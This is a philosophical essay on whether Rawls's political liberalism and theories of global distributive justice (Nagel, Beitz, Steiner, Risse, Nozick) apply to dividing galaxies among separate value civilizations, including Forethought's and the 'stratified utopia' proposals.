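# Political liberalism and the division of resources among separate value civilizations

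## Rawls's closed society and the proposal to divide the future

Political liberalism is a theory about when a state may rightly use its power over citizens who disagree about religion, morality and what makes a life worthwhile. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) developed it, most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded in 2005). He had in mind something like a modern constitutional democracy, whose citizens have to live under the same laws despite these disagreements.

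Some writers on the long-term future now discuss how people with opposed values could live far apart and under different laws. If humanity or its successors settle other star systems and galaxies, or run whole societies inside computer simulations, each value system could have its own region. A *value civilization* is a society organized around one value system and able to live apart from the rest. It is unclear how much of Rawls's theory applies to such civilizations, including whether they would owe each other justice or very little. It is also unclear whether being reasonable, Rawls's test for citizens, is a sensible test for which civilizations get a share of the universe.

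### One law and many doctrines

Rawls came to political liberalism by correcting his earlier work. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) described an ideal society whose members all accept the same principles of justice. Rawls later acknowledged in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) that the book also had them accept the same *comprehensive doctrine*, meaning a religious, moral or philosophical view of what is valuable across the whole of life. This was unrealistic because the theory's own principles guarantee freedom of thought and conscience, and people who have those freedoms end up believing different things. In *Political Liberalism* (2005), Rawls uses the term "the fact of reasonable pluralism" to mean that free institutions normally produce conflicting doctrines that are all reasonable.

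Rawls uses "reasonable" as a technical term. Reasonable people offer fair terms of cooperation and keep them if others do, and they accept that honest reasoning leads people to different doctrines. Rawls calls the sources of this disagreement the *burdens of judgment*. The deepest questions are hard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that conscientious people answer them differently partly because they differ in upbringing, class and occupation. A reasonable citizen can still think her own doctrine true, but she declines to force it on people who reached another one in good faith.

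The disagreement becomes a political problem because a country has only one body of law and enforces it. Either there is an established church or there isn't. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, an essay by the philosopher Gerald Gaus, lays out Rawls's reasoning in steps, which in shortened form run as follows:

- Political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all free and equal citizens may reasonably be expected to endorse.
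- Nobody can reasonably be expected to endorse a doctrine irreconcilable with her own reasonable doctrine.
- Every reasonable doctrine has some reasonable opponent of this kind.
- So no constitution that depends on one comprehensive doctrine is legitimate.
- A constitution that depends only on a narrower political conception of justice can be legitimate, if that conception is irreconcilable with no reasonable doctrine.

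Rawls hopes each citizen will find moral reasons in their own doctrine to support such a conception. He calls this an *overlapping consensus* and prefers it to a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while the balance of power stays the same.

Rawls applies the argument to the Catholic teaching, declared by Pope Boniface VIII in 1302, that there is no salvation outside the Church. Suppose a believer concludes that she cannot accept a constitution that leaves people free to be damned. Rawls replies that it is unreasonable to use the coercive power of all citizens to impose the teaching on those who, given the burdens of judgment, are bound to disagree. He does not reply that the teaching is false.

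Gaus thinks the argument proves more than Rawls wants. People can hold many contested beliefs, such as the belief that God exists or that hard workers deserve more, without holding any comprehensive doctrine, so the important distinction is between what people reasonably dispute and what they don't. People reasonably dispute most of politics, and what they agree on is thin and abstract. If that is right, a shared legal system is harder to justify than Rawls supposed, and separate legal systems look more attractive.

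### The closed society and its members

Rawls's principles apply to the *basic structure*, which is a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken as one system. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls (1978) includes the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organization of the economy and the nature of the family. These institutions assign rights and duties and determine how people share the gains from cooperation.

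Rawls also assumes that the society is *closed*. People enter it by birth and leave it by death, and it supplies everything essential to human life. He gives two different grounds for this. One is methodological: a theory of background justice has to start from a closed system at some level, and a theorist who began with the society of nations would only push the same task one step back. Rawls planned to solve the simpler case and then extend it. A commentary on his work, in a chapter titled *The Law of Peoples*, compares the assumption to economists' assumption of perfect competition when they explain prices.

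The other ground for treating society as closed is about authority. Given liberty of conscience, a Catholic who loses her faith can leave the Church, so its authority over her is voluntary. Rawls denies that a right to emigrate makes the state's authority voluntary in the same way. Political power differs from the power of a club or a congregation partly because people can't leave, and this is part of why it needs such a demanding justification. Relaxing this ground therefore changes the problem the theory addresses, whereas a theorist can relax the first with little loss.

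In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) holds that people are full and equal members of society if and only if they have *two moral powers* to a minimum degree. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Differences in talent above the minimum do not affect anyone's standing.

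To work out which terms are fair, Rawls uses a thought experiment called the *original position*. Representatives of the citizens choose principles from a short list behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing the social position, abilities or conception of the good of the people they represent. They therefore try to secure *primary goods*, such as liberties and income, which are useful for nearly any plan of life. Rawls argues that they would put equal basic liberties first, and would then allow economic inequalities only where positions are open to all and the least advantaged benefit most.

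Rawls defines the two moral powers without reference to biology, but he says that his list of primary goods presupposes general facts about human wants, abilities, nurture and dependence on others. A being with very different needs could have both powers and still find the list unsuitable.

### Two ways to divide the universe

In the same lecture, Rawls says that the alternatives to social cooperation in a closed society are resentful compliance, or resistance and civil war. Living somewhere else would be another alternative if the universe were divided.

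One version comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI and its long-run consequences. They worry that only a narrow range of possible futures captures most of the value available, and they doubt that people will come to agree on which futures those are. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and reasoning errors, but people would still begin from different intuitions and choose different ways of reflecting on them. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

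Rawls's burdens of judgment explain why fallible people with limited experience disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a deeper pluralism than Rawls needed, with disagreement persisting even among people who make no factual or conceptual errors. Their view therefore doesn't support the hope that better reasoning will eventually make the division unnecessary.

In Forethought's example of how to divide the future, most people hold common-sense moral views, on which a common-sense utopia already achieves nearly everything worth having, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a future by its total wellbeing. The majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group then gets a future close to the best possible one by its own standard. Forethought adds that trade might bring this about even if one group were far smaller than the other.

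The example depends on the majority having a *satiable doctrine*, one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost fully. It is an illustration, not a forecast. The essay warns that groups could use threats to extract concessions, that a majority could ban what a minority values most, and that any bargain reflects who held power when it was made. Moorhouse and MacAskill judge a division by how good the result is, both according to each party's own views and according to the correct moral view, whereas Rawls asks whether the terms are fair between persons. A division could do well by Moorhouse and MacAskill's standard and still leave out anyone who had nothing to bargain with.

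A more detailed scheme, called *stratified utopia*, appeared in October 2025. It divides the universe into ten shells around the Earth. It assigns the inner shells to ordinary human values, because these concern what is near in space and time and do not need much of it. It assigns the distant galaxies to unusual values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, because their adherents care about quantity and can wait billions of years. The innermost shell is the present world without factory farming or extreme poverty. A few shells out, people live for centuries or redesign their bodies. Virtual worlds are further out, followed by non-human minds. In the outermost shell, matter is arranged to satisfy some idealized value, possibly with nobody there to experience anything.

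A small calculation shows the appeal. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to unusual values and *y* the share of distant resources that does. Suppose each side cares a hundred times more about its preferred region:

- Ordinary values score 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*).
- Unusual values score *x* + 100*y*.

If the sides split everything equally, each scores 50.5. If the side with ordinary values takes all the nearby resources and the side with unusual values takes all the distant ones, each scores 100. The reverse assignment gives each side 1. These scores depend on the assumed weights. If both sides valued distant resources a hundred times more than near ones, their scores would add up to 101 under every division, so one side could gain only if the other lost.

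The scheme's author thinks it is unlikely. He puts it at about 5%, which he gets by multiplying rough estimates for four premises: resources go to the values that care most about them (75%), ordinary and unusual values have comparable weight when the division happens (50%), ordinary values stay focused on what is near (45%), and the arrangement lasts (30%). He admits that the multiplication is naive and says he could easily change his mind. One critic objected that some values conflict even over what is near. In the critic's example, a person who sees wild nature as almost nothing but suffering cannot compromise with someone who thinks that life under complete AI management is torture. The author answers that people with unusual values mostly care about scale, and therefore about distant resources. Unusual values focused on what is near seem rare to him, though this empirical claim is so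 far untested. He concedes that disputes over sacred sites are more common, and distant resources would not settle those. Some believers would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the mosque there were torn down to make room for it.

### What the proposals drop

Each proposal gives up several of Rawls's assumptions, though not to the same extent.

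| Rawls's assumption | The Milky Way example | Stratified utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Members share a basic structure | Dropped after the division, apart from whatever enforces the bargain | Dropped between shells, apart from the barriers that keep them separate |
| Nobody leaves except by death | Left open | Dropped in part: people may move outward at death, or have a copy do so earlier |
| Citizens are human | Probably dropped outside the Milky Way | Kept in the inner shells, dropped in the outer ones |
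| Aims fit within one society | Kept by the majority, dropped by the utilitarians | Kept by ordinary values, dropped by unusual ones |

The barriers in stratified utopia stop information from flowing inward, so people in the inner shells do not know that the outer ones exist. By most measures of welfare, these people have worse lives than they could have elsewhere, and the author regards this as an injustice that moving them outward at death would soften but not remove. The secrecy also conflicts with Rawls's view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, citizens must be able to endorse their fundamental arrangements freely, and an endorsement does not count if someone has kept them uninformed. Physical separation does not require this secrecy, so a defender of the division could give it up.

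A harder difficulty is that the value civilizations themselves may not stay united. Rawls holds that a free democratic society united around any single comprehensive doctrine is utopian in the bad sense, because only oppressive state power could achieve it. If he is right, separation only postpones pluralism. The founders of a utilitarian galaxy may all be utilitarians, but if their descendants have liberty of conscience, some will not be. The civilization can then let its dissenters leave, suppress them, or stop organizing itself around one value system. The founders could also make their successors *digital minds*, which run on computers and may be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and design them never to change their values. Rawls's argument is about human beings who grow up under free institutions, and it does not obviously apply to minds whose makers chose their convictions.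 Forethought raises a related worry about digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain.

### Four test civilizations

To see what each of Rawls's ideas implies after separation, we can apply it to four imagined civilizations, each able to survive without the others.

The *settled civilization* wants a single star system. Its doctrine is satiable, so a second star system would make almost no difference to its members, who live as free equals. They would be model citizens of Rawls's closed society. The only difficult question they raise is whether others may take everything else merely because the settled civilization does not want it.

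The *expanding civilization* holds a *linear doctrine*, which values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, with no upper limit. Suppose it fills star systems with happy minds, most of them digital. It dislikes war and keeps its agreements. A person with this outlook could be a reasonable citizen in Rawls's sense, so long as she put the constitution first. Her fellow citizens would never have to consider how she would use resources on the scale of galaxies.

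The *hierarchical civilization* is as peaceful as the settled one and honours every treaty, but it denies some of its own members equal standing. These members have the two moral powers, yet they have no say in the laws and cannot hold high office. If a doctrine demanded this within a single society, Rawls would call it unreasonable because it rejects equal citizenship. When the civilization lives apart, this treatment does not harm its neighbours, and the members it does harm may have no way to complain to anyone outside.

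The *crusading civilization* wants a certain practice ended everywhere, including in places it will never visit. This is an *external aim*, an aim about what happens in other people's lives or territory. The practice could be the torture of digital minds or the worship of a rival god. Both cases are worth considering, because a principle that seems right for one may seem badly wrong for the other. Rawls mentions people for whom politics is "a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth", and says that political liberalism does not engage them. This can work in a closed society, where the courts and the police can restrain such people without persuading them, but separate civilizations have no shared courts or police unless they create them.

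## Whether justice binds societies that neither cooperate nor coerce one another

Rawls's principles of justice apply to a basic structure, and value civilizations in different star systems might not share one. Whether they would still owe each other justice depends on what gives rise to duties of justice. Philosophers have mostly argued about this with rich and poor countries in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the modern debate largely to *A Theory of Justice*, whose principles some early readers wanted to apply to the whole world.

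The debate is about *distributive justice*, which here means principles that compare how different people fare. Suppose the settled civilization lives well around its single star while the expanding civilization fills a billion others. Nobody is starving or under attack, so any complaint from the settled civilization's members must be comparative.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel denies in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that distributive justice applies across borders. But he accepts that everyone has rights against violence, slavery and coercion, whether or not they share any institution with the person who threatens them. He also accepts a duty to rescue people in immediate danger if the rescuer can do so without seriously sacrificing their own ends. These duties depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms. So on Nagel's view, one civilization may not attack another, and if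 it learns that a widely used reactor design eventually explodes, it should tell its neighbours. The dispute is over whether it owes them anything once they are safe.

### Cooperation, coercion and humanity

On the cooperation account, people owe each other distributive justice because they together produce the benefits to be divided. Rawls describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. Andrea Sangiovanni develops this idea in *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007). By paying taxes and obeying the law, he argues, residents of a state provide one another with the security and stable property that anyone needs to plan a life, and they owe each other a fair return for it. Sangiovanni thinks these duties do not depend on coercion. He imagines a terrorist attack that disables a just state's police and army for several years, while most people go on complying with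 the law. It would be strange if their duties of equality ended because the state could no longer enforce its laws.

Defenders of the coercion account think the state's use of force is what needs justifying. Michael Blake's version, in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), starts from the value of people controlling their own lives. State coercion takes options away from them, but nobody could make settled plans without enforceable law, so the state can't stop coercing people and must justify the coercion to each of them. Because the state's laws of property, contract and tax determine who ends up with what, Blake thinks this justification must take account of people's relative shares. He sees no comparable legal coercion of foreigners, and so no comparable duty to them.

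On the humanity account, societies can have duties of justice to one another even if they neither cooperate nor coerce one another. Simon Caney argues in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) that if it is unfair for a person's opportunities to depend on class or ethnicity, it is also unfair for them to depend on nationality. Charles Beitz first based global redistribution on economic interdependence between countries, but later held that it is enough that people everywhere have the two moral powers. According to Abizadeh's *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007), Beitz worried that any requirement of existing interaction would arbitrarily favour the status quo.

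### Nagel's argument and its critics

Nagel's version of the coercion account is the most relevant to separate civilizations, because he explains why people may decline to enter relations of justice at all. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. Nobody deserves to be born into a rich family or a rich country, but an undeserved inequality is not unjust merely because it has a large effect on people's lives.
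2. It becomes a matter of justice when people share responsibility for the system that produces it. A state forces its members to obey its rules, and it also makes those rules in their name and expects them to uphold them. They can therefore ask why they should accept arbitrary inequalities.
3. Only sovereign power puts people in this double position.
4. Nobody has a duty to enter such a relation with strangers, just as nobody has a duty to marry and have children, although people who do so take on obligations.
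5. No sovereign power governs the whole world.
6. So people do not owe distributive justice to foreigners, and its absence at the global level is not in itself a reason for regret.

The third premise rests on a point that Nagel takes from Thomas Hobbes. Just institutions need large numbers of people to follow the same rules for a long time, and even people who care about justice need some assurance that others will comply. Nagel thinks only law backed by a monopoly of force can provide this assurance. He expects his cosmopolitan opponents, who hold the humanity account or something close to it, to agree that full global justice would need a global sovereign, but unlike him, they want one. If no government could rule across thousands of light-years, a cosmopolitan would have to regard the lack of justice between distant civilizations as a permanent defect, whereas Nagel would not see it as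 a defect at all.

Nagel finds the choice between the two views difficult and says only that his own is probably correct. He also admits that his view is very convenient for people in rich countries.

The second premise seems the weakest. In Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, the lecturer and one of his students could not see what responsibility for a society's rules has to do with reducing morally arbitrary inequality. Others in the class wondered whether the argument makes the case for equality weaker under a monarchy than in a democracy, since a monarch's subjects are less responsible for the rules.

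A. J. Julius, in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006), and Abizadeh turn this worry into an objection. If justice arises only when a ruler claims to act in people's name, a tyrant can escape its demands by making no such claim and relying on force. Nagel anticipates part of this in a footnote on colonial rule, where he says that a colonial government does rule in its subjects' name, in a broad sense, because it expects them to support its legal system and presents that system as serving their interests. Abizadeh answers that however broadly Nagel reads this condition, it must exclude some cases of pure coercion, or it would add nothing, and in those cases the worst rulers would still owe their subjects the least.

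A defender of Nagel could reply that such a tyrant still violates basic rights, which is worse than distributing income unfairly. I think this reply only partly works, because a tyrant who keeps his subjects safe and fed while giving everything else to his cousins seems to do them a further, distributive wrong. The hierarchical civilization is an easier case for Nagel because it expects its excluded members to uphold its laws, even though they have no say in them. On his broad reading, they therefore have claims of justice against their own society.

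However, the tyrant objection gives no reason to think that distributive justice binds civilizations that leave each other alone. It suggests only that coercion may be enough for distributive justice even when nobody claims to act in the victims' name. Abizadeh's main objection to Blake, that states plainly do coerce foreigners, has the same limit. States use force on a massive scale to keep people from crossing their borders, which profoundly affects those people's lives, but two star systems with no travel between them have no borders to police. The objection would apply again if the expanding civilization posted armed probes around empty galaxies to keep latecomers out.

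Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, question Nagel's view that nothing lies between a humanitarian minimum and full equality. They think there are intermediate duties, such as giving some weight to the interests of everyone an institution's rules affect and answering to those people for the rules. One of their examples is the World Trade Organization, whose rules have large consequences and which most countries can leave formally but not realistically. A council that allocated star systems would be in much the same position. It might not owe every civilization an equal share, but it would owe each a hearing and some regard for its interests.

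### What justice presupposes and what it demands

Abizadeh's distinction between three kinds of condition is more useful here than his objections to Blake and Nagel. When philosophers claim that justice "requires" a basic structure, they could mean any of these:

- An *existence condition* must hold before any demand of justice arises.
- A *constitutive condition* is part of what justice consists in.
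- An *instrumental condition* is a means of achieving justice.

If an existence condition is missing, nobody has done anything unjust. If a constitutive or instrumental condition is missing, people have a duty to bring it about, provided they can.

Abizadeh argues that in the cooperation account the basic structure is only an instrumental condition. Rawls's own reasoning supports this. He observed that many separate fair transactions can gradually produce unfair background conditions, and that no practicable rules for individual buyers and sellers would prevent this, so institutions are needed to correct the result. People who interact without such institutions therefore have a reason to create them, and can't use their absence as an excuse. The existence condition can't be cooperation on fair terms either, since slaves forced to contribute to an economy would then have no claim of justice.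 This leaves a much weaker condition, social interaction of some kind, which Abizadeh thinks trade is enough to meet.

Civilizations that trade but are too far apart to govern together might argue that justice does not apply to them, because signals take decades and so no shared basic structure is possible. Abizadeh answers the parallel claim about a world government by arguing that when the best means of achieving justice is unavailable, people should use the next best. Trading civilizations could still adopt a treaty on fair prices, for example, or agree to share certain discoveries.

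On the cooperation account, societies that do not interact at all owe each other nothing as a matter of justice, and they are not required to start interacting so that justice will apply. But Abizadeh describes a case that makes this uncertain. Two societies have no trade, migration or other contact, yet one pollutes the air and rivers on which the other depends. Some would say that pervasive effects on people's prospects are enough to make justice apply. Rawls gives this view some support, because his other reason for focusing on the basic structure is its profound effect on people's lives. On this view, the expanding civilization could owe justice to people it has never contacted if it used up everything within their reach.

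### Rawls's duty of assistance

Rawls did not extend his domestic principles to relations between societies. *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which sets out principles for a liberal society's foreign policy, includes a duty to assist *burdened societies*, those that lack the political traditions, skills or resources needed to support a just or decent government. The *target* of assistance is a society that can manage its own affairs reasonably and rationally. This target is also a *cut-off*, so the duty ends when a society reaches it, even if it is still relatively poor.

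Rawls defends the cut-off with two examples. In the first, two liberal or decent countries begin with the same wealth and population. One industrializes and saves more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the industrial country is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax it to benefit the pastoral one, but a global principle of equality with no cut-off would require this for as long as the gap lasted.

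In the second example, both countries begin with high population growth and provide equal justice for women. In one, women take up more opportunities in work and politics, and population growth gradually falls to zero. In the other, growth stays high because of religious and social values that the women there freely hold. The country with the stable population again ends up twice as rich, and Rawls again sees no duty to transfer wealth.

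These examples fit two of the test civilizations fairly well. The settled civilization resembles the pastoral country, and it can't demand half of what the expanding civilization builds just because it chose not to build anything itself. The expanding civilization may come to resemble the country with high population growth. If it keeps creating minds until each has very little, it can't require the settled civilization to make up the shortfall. It could qualify for assistance if its institutions started to fail, but Rawls thought that money alone rarely repairs a political culture, so it might be owed mainly advice, which is also the easiest kind of help to send over interstellar distances.

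However, Rawls's examples are persuasive largely because the countries start out equal and are both already above the target. They therefore don't help to justify a division in which one side starts with a single star and the other with a billion. Another objection is that a child born in the pastoral country sixty years after the decision did not choose leisure over wealth. Rawls treats peoples as agents who are responsible for their decisions over time, but anyone who thinks that justice is ultimately owed to individuals will want to know why this child should be poorer as a result.

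### Islands, continents and stars

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), uses a story about ten Robinson Crusoes to question whether cooperation creates claims of distributive justice. Each Crusoe works alone for two years on his own island. They then discover each other by radio and learn how differently they have fared, and they can move goods between the islands. Nozick asks whether the Crusoe with the least could claim something from the others because he is in need, or because his island is naturally the poorest. If he could, such claims do not depend on cooperation. Nozick concludes that each is entitled to keep what he has made.

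The cooperation and coercion accounts imply, as Nozick held, that the poorest Crusoe has no distributive claim, though for different reasons. On the humanity account, he has one as soon as the others can send him something. The plausibility of this view seems to depend a lot on how poor he is. If he is starving, the others should obviously help, but the duty of rescue already explains that. If he lives comfortably and the others have three times as much, the intuition that he has a claim is much weaker. Some of it remains, because he could reasonably resent that his island had worse soil, and on the cooperation account he is owed nothing for that.

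Derek Parfit removes the possibility of transfer. In the *Divided World*, from his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), two halves of humanity do not know of each other's existence, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Parfit compares two states of this world:

- One half is at a level of wellbeing of 100 and the other is at 200.
- Everyone is at 145.

The average is 150 in the unequal state and 145 in the equal one. Nobody in the unequal state has wronged anyone, since neither half could have helped the other. Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit calls people who object to inequality only as a form of wrongdoing, therefore have nothing to object to. A telic egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, can still judge the unequal state worse.

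A third view, which Parfit calls the priority view, reaches a similar result without comparing the two halves with each other. It holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Moving to the equal state gives each person in the poorer half 45 more and each person in the richer half 55 less. The move is an improvement if a unit of benefit to the poorer half counts more than 55/45 (about 1.22) times as much as a unit to the richer half. Someone who judges a division of the universe by how good the result is, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do, could care about a distant and poorer civilization on these grounds while denying that anyone owes it justice.

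Suppose two star systems ten light-years apart can exchange messages but nothing else. If they only send greetings, they do not coordinate anything, so the cooperation account probably does not apply. If they exchange designs for machines and medicines, they are trading. Sangiovanni would still see no duties of equality, because neither side helps to maintain the other's legal order. Brian Barry held that trade creates only a duty to give a fair return. Abizadeh objects that nobody can tell which returns are fair without first asking whether the background conditions are fair. For example, if the poorer system has to hand over its entire scientific archive for the design of one vaccine, it is hard to judge whether the exchange is fair without asking how that system became poorer.

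On the humanity account, distance limits what the richer system can do but doesn't remove its duty. In this example, it can't send matter or energy, but it can send knowledge without losing it. Fulfilling a duty to make opportunities more equal might then take few of its resources.

Messages can also carry threats. Suppose one system threatens to torture minds it controls unless the other stops a religious practice. This is coercion, and Nagel could condemn it as a violation of basic rights without inferring that the threatening system owes its victims an equal share of its wealth. That seems right to me, since the victims can demand only that the system stop.

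### The division as an interaction

Unlike the Crusoes and the two halves of Parfit's world, the parties in the proposals for dividing the universe begin together. Before anyone leaves, they trade with each other and depend on one another's work, and many live under the same laws. They also carry out the division jointly. Rawls and Sangiovanni therefore have reason to say that justice governs the terms of the division, even if they think it would not apply to the civilizations that result.

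On Nagel's view, whether distributive justice applies depends on who divides the resources. If a single state or a world government divides the galaxies among its citizens, it acts in their name and must justify any arbitrary inequality to them. If sovereign countries divide them by treaty, his argument implies that distributive justice does not apply between those countries, however much is at stake. Cohen and Sabel would probably disagree, because a treaty that settles who gets the reachable universe is about as consequential as a rule can be, and no country could realistically opt out of its effects.

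After the division, the relation that gave rise to these duties may end. Nagel holds that people have no duty to enter such relations and may even try to avoid them, but that doesn't imply that people already in one may leave on any terms they like. His comparison with marriage suggests that they may not, since a person may stay single, but a couple who divorce still have to divide the house. If leaving cancelled the duties, a majority that had governed justly until the departure could then take nearly all the galaxies and owe the minority nothing.

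The more plausible position is that justice governs the division and then stops applying, leaving the duties of rescue and non-attack and perhaps Rawls's duty of assistance. Rawls's argument about background conditions fits this view. Within one society, institutions have to keep correcting the distribution because transactions keep disturbing it. Civilizations that no longer trade don't disturb each other's shares in this way. If the division was fair, later differences come mostly from what each civilization chose to do with its share, as in the examples of the two countries.

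A group that received too little in an unfair division of resources would still have a claim after it left, because a debt remains after the partnership that produced it ends. The group might have no way to enforce that claim, which is a reason to settle the terms before anyone leaves.

On the coercion account, whether duties of justice continue after the division also depends on what keeps the civilizations apart. Suppose the parties leave behind a joint force, perhaps an automated one, that stops the expanding civilization from entering the Milky Way. Because the force would go on coercing people under an authority that all the parties gave it, some duties of justice would last as long as the force does, and would cover people born long after the division. If distance alone keeps the civilizations apart, there is no continuing coercion to sustain those duties.

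A civilization that arose independently around a distant star would have taken no part in any of this. The humanity account gives it a claim to a fair share from the start. The cooperation and coercion accounts give it no distributive claim against the others until they begin to deal with it, which may first happen when their ships arrive to take possession of the neighbouring stars.

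## Claims to resources that nobody yet owns

Nobody made the stars, so nobody can claim a larger share of them as a reward for their own work. This may give strangers a claim against one another even if they have never cooperated and share no institutions. Luper-Foy (1992) defends the idea for a single planet in *Justice and Natural Resources*, arguing that present and future people all have a claim of justice to a fair share of what its natural resources yield. Rawls and his libertarian critics both seem hostile to this principle, but Luper-Foy thinks it follows from either approach.

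### Beitz's argument and Rawls's reply

Charles Beitz gave the best-known Rawlsian version in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He grants, for the sake of argument, that states are self-sufficient, which makes this version unusually relevant to separate civilizations. Representatives of the states meet in a second original position to choose principles for relations between them. Beitz adds that they do not know how rich in natural resources their own country is, and reasons as follows:

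1. Nobody deserves to live above an oil field.
2. Natural wealth is even more arbitrary than talent. People develop their talents and build their identities around them, whereas oil just lies in the ground until someone takes it, and then there is less for others.
3. Representatives who might speak for a resource-poor country would want insurance against that bad luck.
4. They would therefore agree to redistribute resources, so that each society has a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

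In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge contrasts Rawls's two-stage procedure with a single global original position, whose members could even ask whether there should be states. He counts Beitz among those who have tried the global version, but the resource argument requires only the two-stage procedure.

A critic could say that the argument depends entirely on its first step, since the veil of ignorance hides natural wealth only because Beitz already regards it as arbitrary. This objection is serious on Earth, where people have drained and farmed their land for centuries and some have built a way of life around it. No one has improved an empty galaxy or become attached to it, so Beitz's premise is easier to defend there than it was for oil.

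Rawls replied in *The Law of Peoples* that a country's political culture, including the civic virtues of its members, affects how it fares far more than its resources do. His examples are Japan, which prospers with few resources, and Argentina, which has had serious difficulties despite having many. He thinks that, except in marginal cases, any society has enough resources to become well-ordered if it is reasonably governed. He concludes that the arbitrary distribution of resources causes no difficulty and that he need not discuss Beitz's principle.

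This reply works well for the settled civilization, which can sustain just institutions around one star, but much less well for the expanding civilization. Suppose a linear doctrine achieves *cR*, where *R* is the amount of resources and *c* is how well the civilization uses them. Among countries, *c* varies enormously, and a country with a low *R* can import what it lacks, as Japan imports oil. Among distant civilizations with mature technology, *c* might be nearly the same everywhere, because designs can travel by radio, while matter is very hard to ship. A civilization with a thousand times the galaxies would then achieve about a thousand times as much by its own standard, and no improvement in its neighbour's political culture would close the gap.

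A defender of Rawls can answer that justice requires only enough resources for just institutions, not enough to realize a doctrine fully. That answer is consistent, but it leaves open who gets the remaining galaxies. Rawls also argues, in discussing territory, that assets deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for them and bears the loss. This may be a reason for every galaxy to have an owner, but it doesn't favour one owner over another.

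Beitz's representatives would probably not insist on equal shares of galaxies either. If they did not know whether their doctrine was satiable or linear, they would see that an equal split leaves the satiable side with vast resources it has no use for. They might prefer to guarantee every civilization a secure minimum and give most of the rest to those who value it. But they would also have to allow for the possibility that the settled civilization's descendants abandon its doctrine in ten thousand years, when every reachable galaxy may already have an owner. Reserving some resources for such descendants would protect them against this and require little sacrifice.

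### Proviso, equal shares and common ownership

Other philosophers ask how anyone comes to own resources in the first place. John Locke held in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people acquire unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. This condition is called the *Lockean proviso*.

Nozick points out that when resources are scarce, a strict reading of the proviso rules out every acquisition, including the first. Suppose Z is the first person who finds too little left. Y, who took the last adequate portion, then violated the proviso. But in that case X, who came before Y, left Y with nothing he could permissibly take, and so on back to the first owner. The number of reachable galaxies is finite, and it keeps falling because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Between two linear civilizations, the strict proviso would therefore rule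 out even the first claim. Nozick's weaker version permits an acquisition if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed open for anyone to use, and it allows the owner to compensate those who would otherwise lose.

Nozick also doubts that labour shows how much someone has acquired. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars owns only that patch, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

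*International liberalism and distributive justice* (Beitz 1999) reviews approaches including a redistributive form of laissez-faire liberalism, which aims to correct unequal appropriation of natural resources. Hillel Steiner's *An Essay on Rights* (1994) is a leading example. Steiner argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so anyone who takes more owes the difference to a fund that pays those who have taken less.

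Suppose the settled and expanding civilizations have the same number of members, and there are a million equally valuable star systems. The settled civilization keeps one and the expanding civilization takes 999,999. Each was entitled to 500,000, so the expanding civilization owes the settled one the value of 499,999 systems. The settled civilization has little use for that much energy, but it could ask instead for something like a guarantee of its safety. The calculation depends on counting members, which becomes contentious if one side can copy its minds.

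Armstrong's *Natural Resources* challenges the idea that the world is a common treasury in which everyone has a birthright, and recommends that egalitarians take a more complex position. One reason to do so is that natural resources are only some of the things that make lives go well, so it seems odd to equalize oil while ignoring education and health. Focusing on natural resources is less odd in a divided universe, where they may be most of what is left to divide if the parties can copy technology and knowledge with almost no effort.

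Mathias Risse defends a weaker entitlement than Steiner does. In *On Global Justice* (2012), he argues that humanity owns the Earth in common, because nobody created its resources and everyone needs them to live. Each co-owner is entitled to an equal opportunity to meet basic needs, so far as this depends on those resources, but not to an equal share. The premise about need fits the Earth much better than a galaxy billions of light-years away, which nobody needs to survive. If we extend his view to space, it entitles everyone to the opportunity to meet their basic needs but doesn't settle how to divide the remaining resources.

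| Civilization | Nozick's proviso | Steiner's equal shares | Risse's view, extended to space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Keeps its star, and has no complaint about galaxies it would never have used | Its members' shares, worth far more than one star | Enough for its members' needs, which one star provides |
| Expanding | Whatever it can take without making others worse off, or with compensation | Its members' shares, plus anything more that it pays for | Surplus resources, so long as others can still meet their needs |
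| Hierarchical | The same as any other civilization | Shares that belong to each member, including those without equal standing | Enough for every member's needs, including those without equal standing |
| Crusading | The same as any other, but no right to attack with it | The same as any other, but no right to attack with it | The same as any other, but no right to attack with it |

None of these theories makes a civilization's share depend on whether its doctrine is reasonable. Anyone who wants to give the crusading civilization less needs a separate argument, perhaps about the danger it poses. Steiner's and Risse's theories do constrain the hierarchical civilization, because on their views the claims belong to individuals. If its rulers kept the whole share, they would be taking resources to which its other members have claims.

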